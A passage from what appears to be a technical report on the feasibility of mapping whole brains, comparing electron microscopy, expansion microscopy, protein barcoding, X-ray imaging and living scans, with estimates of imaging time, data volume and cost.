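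Preparing even a fly's brain, which is smaller than a poppy seed, takes care. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* describes how one team lowered the temperature in steps while drying the tissue, which helped prevent distortion. The team also stained the tissue more heavily than usual, because a darker stain gives a stronger signal and lets the microscope work faster.

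Large blocks stain unevenly because the metals enter from the surface. Diffusion time grows with the square of the distance, so a piece ten times as thick takes about a hundred times as long. If the middle stays pale, its membranes are faint and software merges neighbouring cells. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, samples one millimetre thick routinely stain well. NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* (2024), the summary of a grant to map part of a mouse's brain, lists whole-brain staining among the techniques that must advance before anyone can map the rest.

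A laboratory could cut the brain into millimetre-thick slabs before staining them. But smooth cuts are harder to make in bigger brains, and each cut severs axons that software must later match up. There may be no alternative for a human brain, since even cryoprotectant took about nine months to soak into whole human brains.

### Cutting and imaging

The oldest technique, serial-section transmission electron microscopy, cuts the whole block into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and passes an electron beam through each one. John White's group used it to image the worm, and Davi Bock's laboratory used it to take the 21 million images behind the first complete map of an adult fly's brain. A transmission microscope is fast because it captures its whole field of view at once. It shows very fine detail within each section, but its resolution in depth can be no better than the section's thickness.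 Technicians once handled the fragile sections by hand, but newer systems collect them on a long tape with windows for the beam and run the tape through the microscope automatically.

Scanning electron microscopes sweep a narrow beam across a surface, one pixel at a time, and detect the electrons that come back. This is slower than passing electrons through the tissue, but the tissue does not need to be thin, so the microscope can image the face of a solid block.

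Serial block-face scanning puts a diamond knife inside the microscope. The microscope images the face of a block of tissue, the knife shaves off 25 to 100 nanometres, and the microscope images the new face. Successive pictures line up well because the block stays in place. The shavings are waste, so nobody can re-image a layer that came out badly. *Progress Towards Mammalian Whole-Brain Cellular Connectomics*, a 2016 review, warns that the debris can also cause trouble inside the microscope. A whole mammal brain would require a much larger cutting machine that was still stiff and precise enough to remove such thin layers.

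Focused ion beam milling replaces the knife with a beam of charged atoms that strips away only 5 to 20 nanometres at a time. The voxels can then be cubes, which suits tracing software. Milling is slow, however. *En bloc preparation of Drosophila brains enables high-throughput FIB-SEM connectomics* gives an early rate of 6,000 cubic micrometres a day, at which the brain and nerve cord of one fly would have taken about 37 years. According to *Enhanced FIB-SEM systems for large-volume 3D imaging*, milling also becomes unstable once the tissue extends more than 60 to 100 micrometres along the beam, and the uneven removal of material leaves streaks and waves in the images.

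Cutting the sample into slabs with a hot knife and milling each slab separately solved both problems. The record map came from a male fly prepared this way. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* reports that an oil-lubricated diamond knife, set to 90 °C, moved through the resin at 0.05 millimetres per second and cut slabs 20 micrometres thick. The team checked each slab under a light microscope and then with X-rays. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* reports that seven ion-beam microscopes then imaged the 66 slabs over a year, producing 160 trillion voxels, each 8 nanometres on a side.

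The hot knife leaves the tissue intact to within about 20 nanometres of each cut, but the slabs still don't fit together perfectly. In IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, Michał Januszewski of Google says his team used a generative AI model to make the tissue look seamless. This helps the tracing software, but it cannot recover lost tissue. If the model joined two axons wrongly, the seam would look just as smooth. A fly's nervous system has few such seams, but an axon running one centimetre through a larger brain would cross 500 of them.

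Ion-beam milling is also far too slow for mammals, even if the brain is cut into slabs first. At the pace of the male fly scan, imaging a mouse brain would take one microscope more than 40,000 years.

For larger volumes, many laboratories cut all the sections first, collect them on solid tape or silicon wafers, and image them with a scanning electron microscope. Depth resolution is again limited by section thickness, usually 30 to 50 nanometres, but the sections survive, so technicians can stain them again or re-image unclear areas. The cutting has to be very reliable, because wrinkles and chatter (ripples left by a vibrating knife) spoil a section.

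Flat sections on a solid support also suit multi-beam scanning microscopes, which scan with dozens of beams at once. *High-resolution, high-throughput imaging with a multibeam scanning electron microscope* (Eberle, Mikula and colleagues, 2015) described a machine with 61 beams, and current ones have 91.

*Fast imaging of millimeter-scale areas with beam deflection transmission electron microscopy* (2024) reports a peak rate of 1.8 billion pixels a second for a 91-beam microscope imaging brain tissue, and Zanichelli and colleagues give a peak twice as high, but over months of work the rate falls to between 100 and 200 million. One large dataset from a 61-beam machine averaged 190 million. Its beams spent 200 billionths of a second on each pixel, compared with 50 for the 1.8 billion figure, so the machine could not have exceeded 305 million even if it had never paused. Fewer beams and longer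 exposures explain most of the shortfall, and the rest comes from moving the sample, refocusing and maintenance.

The 2016 review estimated that imaging a whole mammal's brain in an acceptable time would require a sustained rate of more than a billion pixels a second, counting the time spent moving the sample. Ten years later, a single machine's sustained rate is still five to ten times too low.

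### The mouse volume

In 1979 Francis Crick gave "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue" as an example of something neuroscientists could not hope to have. As late as 2020, the largest mammalian dataset was about 0.07 cubic millimetres, according to *A petascale automated imaging pipeline for mapping neuronal circuits*. The MICrONS project has since imaged about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025, *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*). Before imaging the tissue, the team recorded the activity of about 76,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos.

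At the Allen Institute, a machine cut the tissue into 27,972 sections, each about 40 nanometres thick, and laid them on tape. People watched the machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop the knife if several sections in a row might be lost. Losing one section does limited harm, because an axon's position usually shifts only a little across the gap. If several are missing, each axon on one side may have many possible continuations on the other. Five automated transmission electron microscopes then imaged 26,652 of the sections over about six months.

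Despite these precautions, the dataset has visible damage. The team had to change the knife and trim the block again partway through, which split the volume into two parts. Software traced the parts separately, though they line up well enough for people to follow cells across the boundary. Some sections cracked or folded. Large folds shifted the tissue around them and were the main cause of tracing errors. Software could correct the shift but not restore the tissue hidden inside the folds. Images from near the top and bottom of the cortex also had many defects.

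For the final map, the team chose a run of about 20,000 sections, of which about 0.1% were missing, never two in a row. That is excellent for a cubic millimetre, but in a larger brain cut to the same standard, an axon running one centimetre across the sections would cross about 250 gaps.

### The human volume

The largest human sample, called H01, came from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy. Surgeons removed a piece of her temporal cortex to reach a damaged area beneath it, and researchers quickly fixed the piece. Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues (2024) cut it into 5,019 sections, collected these on tape and imaged them with a 61-beam microscope (*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*). The pixels were 4 nanometres across, and the images take up about 1.4 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

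Cutting compresses each section, so it comes off the knife smaller than the block face. The team corrected for this when they calculated the sample's volume as 1.05 cubic millimetres. Without the correction, a map would show the wrong lengths and shapes for cells, even if every connection were right.

H01 is a slab about 3 millimetres long, 2 wide and 0.17 thick. The team oriented it so that the main branches of many neurons ran within it, which let them follow those branches from one layer of the cortex to another. Large parts of most neurons' wiring still lie outside the sample.

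This tissue came from a living patient and was small enough for fixative to reach the middle quickly, advantages that a brain preserved after death would lack. But *Ultrastructure of precapillary sphincters and the neurovascular unit* notes that the tissue's blood vessels had collapsed and that the ends of the supporting cells around them were swollen. Shapson-Coe and colleagues also cannot rule out subtle effects of long-term epilepsy or its treatment.

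Published cell counts for H01 vary because some include all cells and others only neurons. *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* (Jain, 2024) lists about 16,000 neurons, 32,000 supporting cells (glia) and 8,000 blood vessel cells, which add up, allowing for rounding, to the usual total of about 57,000. The MICrONS figure of more than 200,000 also includes all types of cells.

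| | MICrONS (mouse) | H01 (human) |
|---|---|---|
| Sections cut | 27,972, about 40 nm thick | 5,019, about 34 nm thick |
| Microscopes | five transmission | one 61-beam scanning |
| Imaging time | about six months | 326 days |
| Image data | 2 petabytes | 1.4 petabytes |
| Cells of all kinds | more than 200,000 | about 57,000 |
| Neurons | 84,035 separated so far, in the larger part | about 16,000 |
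| Synapses found by software | 524 million | 150 million |

### How long a whole brain would take

A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres. With voxels 10 nanometres wide, each cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ of them, so the brain contains 5 × 10¹⁷. A microscope that runs continuously at 200 million voxels a second images about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ a year. One microscope would therefore need about 80 years, and twenty would need four, which is the estimate Zanichelli and colleagues give.

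A human brain of 1.2 litres is 2,400 times larger. It contains 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels and would take about 190,000 machine-years to image. Finishing in ten years would require 19,000 microscopes, and only a handful of facilities now have more than a few of that kind.

These figures are sensitive to voxel size. Doubling the edge from 10 to 20 nanometres, which is still within the accepted range, cuts the number of voxels, and so the time, by a factor of eight. A project could use the larger voxels only if software can follow the thinnest axons reliably when they are just two or three voxels wide.

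The assumed imaging speed is also optimistic. Imaging H01 took 326 days, an average of about 50 million pixels a second, which is a quarter of the assumed rate. MICrONS needed about two and a half machine-years for roughly the same volume. The table extrapolates from the pace of both projects to whole brains.

| Assumption | Mouse brain (machine-years) | Human brain (machine-years) |
|---|---|---|
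| 20 nm voxels, 200 million a second | 10 | 24,000 |
| 10 nm voxels, 200 million a second | 80 | 190,000 |
| Pace of H01 | about 430 | about 1 million |
| Pace of MICrONS | about 1,250 | about 3 million |

Both projects were working at this scale for the first time and used pixels only 4 nanometres across, so a dedicated facility should do better. But the gap between the second row and the last two shows how much the four-year estimate for a mouse depends on machines running almost without stopping.

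Cutting would also be slow. At the MICrONS rate of 12 days per cubic millimetre, one cutting machine would need about 16 years for a mouse brain and 40,000 for a human one. Larger sections would shorten this, but a single accident would destroy more tissue.

At two bytes a voxel, storing the images would take one exabyte (a thousand petabytes) for a mouse brain and 2.4 zettabytes (2.4 million petabytes) for a human brain. H01 used about one byte per pixel, which would halve the human figure to 1.2 zettabytes. Januszewski (2023), in *Google Research embarks on effort to map a mouse brain*, similarly estimates up to a zettabyte and calls this beyond existing technology. Zanichelli and colleagues cite software that compresses such images 128-fold, which would reduce 2.4 zettabytes to about 19 exabytes, although the tracing software would still have to process the whole volume.

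A large, well-run facility could therefore image a mouse brain if someone solves the staining problem. It could not image a human brain under any of the assumptions in the table, since even the most favourable require 2,400 microscopes running for ten years.

### Faster microscopes and wider access

Microscopes can save time by scanning only selected parts of a sample slowly. Harvard Gazette's *Want to speed brain research?* (2026) describes SmartEM, a system for doing this that researchers at Harvard, MIT and two partner organisations published in January 2026. A scanning microscope first makes a quick, poor-quality image of the whole sample. A neural network then picks out the synapses and the places where tracing is likely to fail, and the microscope rescans only these, more slowly. Software blends the two scans into one picture of even quality.

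The system cut the time to scan a worm's brain and body from about 1,400 hours to 200. Jeff Lichtman, one of the researchers, says the resulting wiring diagram is identical. The method depends on the network detecting every place that needs a second scan, and the team has tested it only on small samples of worm, mouse and human tissue.

SmartEM runs on single-beam microscopes, which are common in universities. Its makers expect that, with further improvements, a single-beam microscope could match a multi-beam machine costing millions of dollars. Applying the same sevenfold speedup to multi-beam machines would be more useful for large brains, reducing the time to image a human brain from 190,000 machine-years to about 27,000. That may be difficult because the beams in current machines sweep across the sample together, so one beam cannot spend longer on a spot than the others.

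Other engineers are trying to reduce the time lost between images. Beam-deflection transmission microscopy steers the electron beam to several neighbouring areas before the sample moves. Another technique collects thicker sections and wears down their surfaces with a broad beam of gas clusters, imaging each newly exposed surface. This could combine the fine depth resolution of ion-beam milling with the speed of imaging with many electron beams at once.

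The remaining option is to use more machines. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods* mentions proposals for industrial facilities where hundreds of electron microscopes would image a mammal's brain in parallel. That number is realistic for a mouse, since imaging its brain in four years at H01's pace would take a little over a hundred multi-beam microscopes.

A group led from Harvard is attempting an intermediate step before anyone builds such a facility. It plans to image 10 to 15 cubic millimetres around the hippocampus of a mouse, or 2 to 3% of the brain. Januszewski expects this to produce about 25 petabytes of data, more than ten times as much as MICrONS did. The five-year project began in 2023, and its stated purpose is to find out whether the methods can scale to the whole brain.

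The largest new programme of 2026 aims instead to image samples for scientists who lack the equipment to do it themselves. The University of Vermont's *UVM Launches $19 Million National Observatory to Unlock Secrets of Neurobiology* announced the five-year project in September. Bock leads it, and the US National Science Foundation is funding it. Vermont will contribute fast electron microscopes, and the University of California San Diego will prepare samples and process the data.

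Bock has planned four pilot projects to test the observatory on different organisms and on samples of different sizes. One will compare the eye cells of different animals, including sharks, and another will study single-celled organisms, according to NEPM's *UVM receives $19M grant to create a national neuroscience hub* (2026). The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that he would rather build a pipeline for many small projects than seek another "Mount Everest" connectome. Brain copying could still benefit, because routine use by outsiders would expose weak points in staining, cutting and automation that a team working on a single brain might work around.

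## Rival ways to image a brain: expanded tissue, X-rays and living scans

Cutting a human brain about 15 centimetres long into 30-nanometre sections would produce five million of them, and an electron microscope would reveal little about their proteins. Two other methods avoid such thin sections. Expansion microscopy swells tissue in a gel until its wiring is visible under an ordinary light microscope, and X-rays can image the inside of thick pieces. Both methods require a dead brain, and scanning a living one in the same detail is so far only an idea.

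### How swelling sharpens the image

The smallest distance a light microscope can resolve is roughly d = 0.61λ/NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For green light of 530 nanometres and a good lens with an NA of 1.15, d is about 280 nanometres. Resolution in depth is worse, at about 730 nanometres.

Expansion microscopy moves the parts of the tissue further apart while leaving these limits unchanged. If d is the smallest distance the microscope can resolve, and the tissue swells evenly by a factor E in every direction, the microscope can just separate two points that were originally d/E apart. The effective resolution is therefore d/E. With sixteenfold swelling, 280 nanometres becomes about 18, and 730 becomes about 46.

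The first version of expansion microscopy, published in 2015, swelled tissue about fourfold and reached a resolution of about 70 nanometres, according to the review *Advanced Technologies for Local Neural Circuits in the Cerebral Cortex*. Chemical anchors tie the proteins in fixed tissue to a water-absorbing gel formed throughout it. An enzyme then digests the tissue so that it no longer holds together, and added water swells the gel, which moves the anchored molecules apart but keeps their arrangement. At 70 nanometres, the thinnest axons still blur into their neighbours.

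*Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues, 2025) describes LICONN (light-microscopy-based connectomics), a method that expands brain tissue sixteenfold by swelling it twice. Researchers at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and Google developed the method, which has six main steps.

1. A pump sends fixative through the heart of an anaesthetised mouse. The fixative contains acrylamide, an ingredient of the gel, which bonds to molecules in the cells.
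2. Technicians cut the brain into slices, usually 50 micrometres thick, and treat them with epoxides that stabilise the proteins and give them more anchors.
3. They form the first gel inside a slice, heat it in detergent at 95 °C for 100 minutes to loosen the tissue, and soak it in water. It swells about fourfold.
4. If they want to see particular proteins, they add antibodies that stick to them and carry a fluorescent dye.
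5. A second gel, which does not swell, keeps the first from shrinking while a third forms through both. The third gel then swells everything about fourfold again.
6. Another dye stains nearly all the proteins, which makes the outlines and contents of every cell visible.

The gels must stay independent of one another, so the team neutralises any leftover reactive groups before adding the next gel. Expansion across four samples averaged 15.4-fold, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Assuming the average for every sample could therefore easily make lengths wrong by a tenth and volumes by a third.

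Expanded tissue is mostly water, so it scatters little light, and a microscope can focus on successive depths without slicing the tissue between them. But expanding a brain sixteenfold in each direction increases its volume 4,096-fold, which would turn a mouse brain into two litres of gel and a human brain into almost five cubic metres.

### What LICONN achieved

The largest volume the team analysed was about a million cubic micrometres of mouse cortex, or a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. The human sample H01 was about a thousand times larger. A microscope that scanned about 300 points of light at once imaged the LICONN volume in six and a half hours, at 17 million voxels a second including pauses.

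That is about a tenth of the rate that the fastest electron microscopes sustain, but LICONN's voxels measured about 10 by 10 by 26 nanometres, over four times the volume of H01's. One microscope would need about 390 years to image a mouse brain at LICONN's pace, compared with about 430 at H01's. A human brain would take over 900,000 years at LICONN's pace. Tavakoli and colleagues had not optimised for speed, and they used a type of microscope that many laboratories already own. Expansion would still require thousands of machines, but they could be cheaper.

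To check whether people could trace axons in the images, the team used mice in which a few neurons make a green fluorescent protein. Two people traced 37 stretches of axon without seeing the green signal, then settled their disagreements. They took one wrong turn in 0.88 millimetres of axon. One error is too few to give a reliable rate, but if that rate held, tracing an axon whose branches total ten centimetres would produce more than a hundred errors.

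Dendritic spines, the small knobs that receive most excitatory signals, are also hard to follow because their necks are thin. In randomly chosen cubes of cortex, an expert could trace 93% of spines to a dendrite. Software correctly traced 92.8% of the path in a set of test fibres, and human correction raised this to 95.6%. Tavakoli and colleagues consider the software's result comparable to the best results from electron microscopy.

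LICONN also needs far fewer cuts. The team obtained good images from slices 300 micrometres thick, and at that thickness a human brain would make about 500 slices. The lens can focus only 0.6 millimetres into the gel, equal to less than 40 micrometres of original tissue, so a thick slice needs several rounds of imaging. After each round, a blade removes most of the imaged gel but leaves some to overlap with the next round. Twelve rounds gave a continuous volume 205 micrometres deep, and the team could trace fibres across the joins. These cuts lose no data because they fall in gel that has already been imaged, and only the cuts that first divide the brain into slices lack this overlap.

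### Proteins and electrical connections

Expansion's main scientific advantage is that it can show the wiring and selected proteins together. Tavakoli and colleagues marked one protein found at excitatory synapses, which make the receiving cell more likely to fire, and another found at inhibitory synapses, which make it less likely to fire. On 11 stretches of dendrite, 90% of the synapses were excitatory and 10% inhibitory. A model of the brain needs to distinguish the two types, which electron microscopists usually infer from the shapes of cells and synapses.

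An automatic detector that used protein markers scored 0.90 for finding complete excitatory synapses, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. A neural network trained to predict the markers from the general protein stain scored 0.92. Predicting the markers is useful because a microscope can separate only a few colours at once. Prediction works less well for inhibitory synapses, whose structure is less distinctive, and the team did not attempt it for them.

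LICONN can also reveal gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between cells that electron microscopes usually miss. An antibody against the protein connexin-43 labelled them clearly, but these junctions were between astrocytes, a type of supporting cell. Neurons build most of theirs from a different protein, connexin-36. Mapping the electrical connections between neurons would require an antibody that still recognises connexin-36 after the heat and detergent, which make some proteins lose the shape their antibodies recognise.

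Nobody has yet combined LICONN with the preservation methods needed to copy a human brain. The mice used for LICONN received a fixative containing acrylamide while they were alive. A stored human brain would have been fixed differently, probably with glutaraldehyde, whose strong cross-links could keep the tissue from expanding evenly.

### Barcodes that reunite broken neurons

Where a fold or a lost section interrupts an axon, software can match the fragments only by position and shape. A barcode, a combination of molecules that marks one neuron, gives the software another way to match them. E11 Bio (2025), a non-profit in California, notes that colouring cells with fluorescent proteins yields only a few hundred distinguishable hues. RNA or DNA barcodes are far more varied, but they are too sparse within the cell to show its shape.

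E11 Bio's method, PRISM, uses proteins that fill the whole cell. In *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* (2025), Park, Sheridan and colleagues injected a mixture of viruses into the hippocampus of mice. Each virus carried the gene for one of 18 protein tags, and each neuron took up a random selection, which allows 262,143 (2¹⁸ − 1) combinations. At least three weeks later, the team fixed the brains, sliced them and swelled the slices fivefold. They then stained a few tags at a time with antibodies, which they stripped off between rounds. Twelve rounds of imaging showed all 18 tags and five synaptic proteins.

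To match fragments, software averages the brightness of each tag within a fragment, which gives a list of 18 numbers. It compares two lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity, (a · b)/(|a||b|), which is 1 if both fragments contain the same tags in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. The software joins two fragments if their ends are close together and their similarity is high. This relies on a neuron having the same barcode everywhere, and the measurements were encouraging, with tag brightness in the cell body predicting 82% of the variation in brightness at the far end of the traced branch.

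With barcodes, software could follow a fibre about eight times as far before making an error as it could in the same tissue in one colour. This does not show that PRISM traces better than electron microscopy. In a test region, the final matching step cut a measure of false breaks by 60% but nearly tripled the corresponding measure of false joins, which started much lower.

### What barcodes have yet to prove

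The PRISM volume is about 10 million cubic micrometres, ten times LICONN's, but its voxels are coarser, at 35 by 35 by 80 nanometres. The map is also sparse, because only 146 of the 298 cell bodies in the volume carried any tag and the tracing software cannot detect untagged tissue. It therefore shows selected neurons rather than a connectome. Park and colleagues suggest combining barcodes with a stain for all cells and with greater expansion.

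They also tested large gaps only in simulation, where the software could reconnect fibres across gaps of up to hundreds of micrometres. Searching across a longer gap makes it more likely that the software will find another neuron with the same barcode. About 80% of the tagged cell bodies had a barcode that no other cell in the volume shared. In simulations based on the same data, that share fell to 50% with about 5,000 cells.

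Park and colleagues say that increasing the number of tags to 30 could give every cell in a mouse brain its own barcode, since 2³⁰ is about a billion. By a rough calculation, this depends heavily on how many cells each tag reaches. If each of n tags reaches a share p of the cells, independently of the others, two random cells have the same barcode with probability (p² + (1 − p)²)ⁿ. When p is one half and n is 30, that probability is one in a billion, and only about 6% of a mouse's 70 million neurons would share a barcode with another. In the experiment, however, each tag reached an average of 22% of the labelled cells. At that rate, even with 30 tags, two random cells would have a one in 300,000 chance of matching, and each neuron would share its barcode with more than 200 others on average. Differences in brightness would separate some of these, and barcodes only need to be unique among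 the fragments that the software compares. A human brain would need about 40 tags, each reaching half of its cells, to have a similarly small share of neurons with matching barcodes as a mouse brain with 30 such tags.

A harder problem for copying a person is that only living neurons can make the barcodes, so nobody can add them to a preserved brain. A volunteer would need gene therapy that reached nearly every neuron weeks before death. Even a direct injection into a small part of the mouse brain labelled only half of the cells there.

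Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, set out E11 Bio's plan to increase the variety of barcodes and the imaged volume about tenfold each year and map a whole mouse brain by the end of 2029. Most of the expected saving would come from reducing human correction, the largest projected cost. A mouse brain is 50,000 times the volume published in September 2025, so reaching that scale would take nearly five tenfold increases. In July 2026, E11 Bio's home page, *Scalable brain circuit mapping for transformative neuroscience*, still displayed the 10-million-cubic-micrometre reconstruction.

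Barcodes can also be used to map connections without images. Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits* describes Connectome-seq, in which neurons carry RNA barcodes to their synapses. Researchers isolate the synapses and sequence the barcodes, and two barcodes found at the same synapse belong to connected neurons. Boxuan Zhao's group at the University of Illinois has mapped more than 1,000 mouse neurons this way and hopes to map the whole brain. Sequencing is fast and cheap, but isolating the synapses discards the shapes of the cells and the exact position of each contact, which a detailed model of a neuron would need. The method also requires neurons to have barcodes while the brain is alive.

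### X-rays that can see synapses

Electrons penetrate at most a few hundred nanometres of tissue. X-rays can pass through millimetres or centimetres, so a scanner can rotate an intact block of tissue in the beam, record it from many angles and compute a three-dimensional image, much as a hospital CT scanner does. The finest images need a synchrotron, a large ring-shaped accelerator that produces extremely bright X-rays.

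Radiation damage limits the resolution of X-ray imaging. The dose needed grows with the fourth power of the resolution, so seeing details five times smaller takes 625 times the dose. Too much radiation deforms the sample and eventually makes it disintegrate.

Bosch, Aidukas and colleagues (2025), in *Nondestructive X-ray tomography of brain tissue ultrastructure*, pushed this limit back in three ways. They kept the samples below −178 °C, embedded them in a tough resin from the nuclear and aerospace industries, and used software to correct for movement within the tissue during the scan. They imaged the samples by ptychography, in which a narrow beam steps across the sample in overlapping spots. A detector records how the tissue scatters the beam at each spot, and an algorithm reconstructs the tissue's structure from these patterns. The resolution depends on the scattering and the dose, not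 on the width of the beam.

The best image had a resolution of 38 nanometres in a sample of about 10 by 10 by 5 micrometres, or half a millionth of a cubic millimetre. The image required a dose of about 2.5 billion grays (a gray is one joule of absorbed energy per kilogram). Electron microscopy later confirmed that the fine structure was intact.

The team used the same follow-up to check how many synapses the X-rays had shown. In a larger sample, imaged at about 50 nanometres, annotators looked at random cubes and found 65% of those that contained a synapse. Of the cubes they marked as containing one, 80% did. Results at the higher dose seemed better, but that test covered only 29 cubes. Software also broke or wrongly joined some of the thinner fibres. X-rays can therefore detect many synapses but cannot yet support a reliable connectome.

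By the fourth-power rule, going from 38 to 20 nanometres would take 13 times the dose, or over 30 billion grays. The tough resin has survived 11.5 billion. Bosch and colleagues are more optimistic, citing theoretical estimates that this resistance is enough to image a whole mouse brain at better than 20 nanometres. For both the rule and these estimates to be right, future instruments would have to get much more information from each unit of dose. Switching to a different form of X-ray imaging is unlikely to solve this, because *Experimental comparison of X-ray ptychographic and holographic nanotomography of metal-stained neuronal tissue* found that two techniques gave similar contrast and resolution on the same sample.

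### Thicker slices and missing information

Metal-stained tissue several millimetres thick also requires higher-energy X-rays, which synchrotrons produce with less brilliance and detectors capture less efficiently. A block that thick would extend beyond the depth over which the image stays sharp. One compromise is laminography, which tilts the axis of rotation so that the beam can pass through a wide, flat slab. Bosch and colleagues suggest using a hot knife to cut slabs 10 to 50 micrometres thick, which would mean 3,000 to 15,000 slabs for a human brain.

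Fang, Levitan and colleagues released the first X-ray laminography dataset of mouse brain at the nanometre scale in *Advanced Brain Tissue Imaging via Data-Consistent Diffusion Priors in Laminographic X-Ray Nanoimaging* (2026). They imaged a circle 27 micrometres across in a slice about 5 micrometres thick. The tilt used in laminography leaves a cone-shaped gap in the data because no view records certain details perpendicular to the slice, so membranes smear from one layer into the next.

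To fill the gap, the team trained a generative AI model on complete X-ray scans of other brain tissue. The model generates a realistic structure, and a second step adjusts it to fit the measurements, repeatedly. In a simulated scan with a known answer, the match between the recovered and true signal inside the gap rose from 0.69 with a conventional method to 0.87. The real scan also looked sharper, but there was no complete version to check it against. The adjustment step cannot correct details that the scan never measured, and a plausible membrane in the wrong place is worse for tracing than a visible blur. Fang and colleagues partly address this by running the process 20 times and marking where the results differ, so that tracing software could treat those places with caution.

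Speed is an equally serious obstacle. The scan recorded 1,082 spots from each of 752 angles, for a tenth of a second each. The exposures alone took more than 22 hours for about 2,900 cubic micrometres. At that pace, scanning the volume LICONN imaged in six and a half hours would take ten months. Newer synchrotrons are much brighter and should make this much faster.

### Coarse X-ray maps of whole human brains

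X-ray imaging is very fast at coarser resolutions. *Quantifying Mesoscale Neuroanatomy Using X-Ray Microtomography* describes a scan that recorded 10.6 billion voxels, each 0.65 micrometres wide, in about six minutes. The scan covered nearly 3 cubic millimetres of tissue, more than the MICrONS and H01 volumes combined. Images at this resolution show cell bodies and blood vessels but not synapses.

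Imaging whole human brains at similar scales is becoming feasible. The SYNAPSE collaboration, a group of synchrotron laboratories in the Asia-Pacific region, aims to image one at 0.3 micrometres, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. In April 2026, Chourrout and colleagues covered scales from a human hemisphere at 20 micrometres to single myelinated axons (nerve fibres with a fatty insulating sheath) in a block of tissue.

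These projects are further from copying a brain than they sound. A resolution of 0.3 micrometres is six times the width of the thinnest axons. Improving it to 20 nanometres would take about 50,000 times the radiation dose, by the fourth-power rule, and produce over 3,000 times as many voxels. Coarse maps could still help a copying project. Before anyone spent years slicing the brain, they could show large regions that preservative or stain had missed. They could also help match the thicker axons across cuts.

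### Scanning a living brain

A scan that left the person alive would avoid both preservation and slicing, but hospital scanners capture far too little detail. A routine magnetic resonance image (MRI) has voxels about a millimetre wide, and a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains around 150 million synapses. The sharpest research scans have voxels a few tenths of a millimetre wide.

Physics prevents MRI from closing this gap. The scanner detects hydrogen, mostly in water, and a voxel 20 nanometres wide contains 125 trillion times less water than one a millimetre wide, so its signal is weaker by the same factor. In a hundredth of a second, a typical water molecule in brain tissue also diffuses four or five micrometres, about 90 times the width of the thinnest axon.

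Other forms of radiation fail for different reasons.

- Visible and infrared light scatter so strongly in living tissue that sharp images of cells extend only about a millimetre deep.
- Electrons require a vacuum and extremely thin samples.
- X-rays penetrate well enough, but the dose behind the 38-nanometre image was about 500 million times one that would probably kill a person.
- Sound with a wavelength of 20 nanometres would fade almost as soon as it entered the tissue.

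The closest anyone has come is in small pieces of living tissue. A technique called LIONESS fills the spaces between cells with dye, so the cells appear dark, and uses machine learning to sharpen the picture. According to Tavakoli and colleagues, LIONESS is not accurate enough to trace circuits.

Implanted sensors could avoid the problem of distance, but they mainly measure activity, so researchers would still have to infer the wiring even from a perfect recording of every spike. The best electrode probes record several thousand neurons at once. Even at 10,000 neurons per probe, a human brain would need over eight million probes, each of which would damage tissue as it went in. Heat is another limit. Sending one bit from each of 86 billion neurons a thousand times a second would mean transmitting 86 trillion bits a second. If a wireless sensor used 10 trillionths of a joule per bit, transmission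 alone would release 860 watts inside a brain that normally uses about 20.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil and others have imagined sending billions of microscopic robots through the brain's capillaries to scan it from within. A robot the size of a blood cell could get within a few tens of micrometres of most neurons, but the synapses would still be on the other side of the vessel wall. A robot imaging them from inside the vessel would face the same limits on light, sound and radiation as any other microscope. A robot that left the vessel to reach them would have to pass through gaps between cells that are only tens of nanometres wide, so it could be no larger than a small virus. Nobody knows how to build a machine of that size that can navigate, sense, store data and report its position. The brain would also keep changing during the scan, so a slow scan would combine recordings of synapses made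 at different moments.

### The approaches compared

The speeds below are the volume of tissue one instrument images per hour, because counting voxels would favour methods with small voxels. The figure for electron microscopy comes from H01, and the one for synapse-scale X-rays counts only the exposures in the laminography scan. LICONN is the closest rival to electron microscopy, with similar speed and much more molecular information, but no densely traced LICONN volume is yet even a hundredth the size of the largest electron-microscope datasets.

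| Approach | Resolution | Largest volume so far | Speed (µm³ an hour) | Molecular information | Slicing | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | pixels of 4 to 8 nm, layers of 8 to 40 nm | about 1 mm³ of mammal brain | about 130,000 | very little | every 30 to 40 nm, or milling | number of sections and microscopes |
| Expansion with all cells stained (LICONN) | about 20 nm, 50 nm in depth | about 0.001 mm³ | about 150,000 | a few chosen proteins at a time | slices of 50 to 300 µm | huge swollen volume, untested on stored human brains |
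| Expansion with barcodes (PRISM) | voxels of 35 × 35 × 80 nm | about 0.01 mm³, half the neurons labelled | no figure | 18 tags and five synaptic proteins | slices of 50 µm | neurons must make the tags before death |
| Synapse-scale X-rays | 38 to 50 nm | about 0.000008 mm³ | about 130 | very little | small pillars or thin slabs | radiation dose and speed |
| Coarse X-rays | 0.3 to 20 µm | human hemisphere, at 20 µm | about 29 billion, with 0.65 µm voxels | very little | none, or large blocks | cannot show synapses |
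| Living scan (MRI) | about 1 mm, at best a few tenths | whole human brain | whole brain in minutes | very little | none | weak signal and moving water |

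## Tracing neurons through the images, and what a whole brain would cost

A finished scan is a stack of grey pictures with no labels showing where one cell ends and the next begins. Software has to divide the pictures into neurons, find the synapses and work out which cells each synapse joins. People then correct the software's mistakes, a step called proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that proofreading accounts for over 95% of the total cost of mapping a mammal's brain with electron microscopes, so the cost depends mainly on how many mistakes the software makes.

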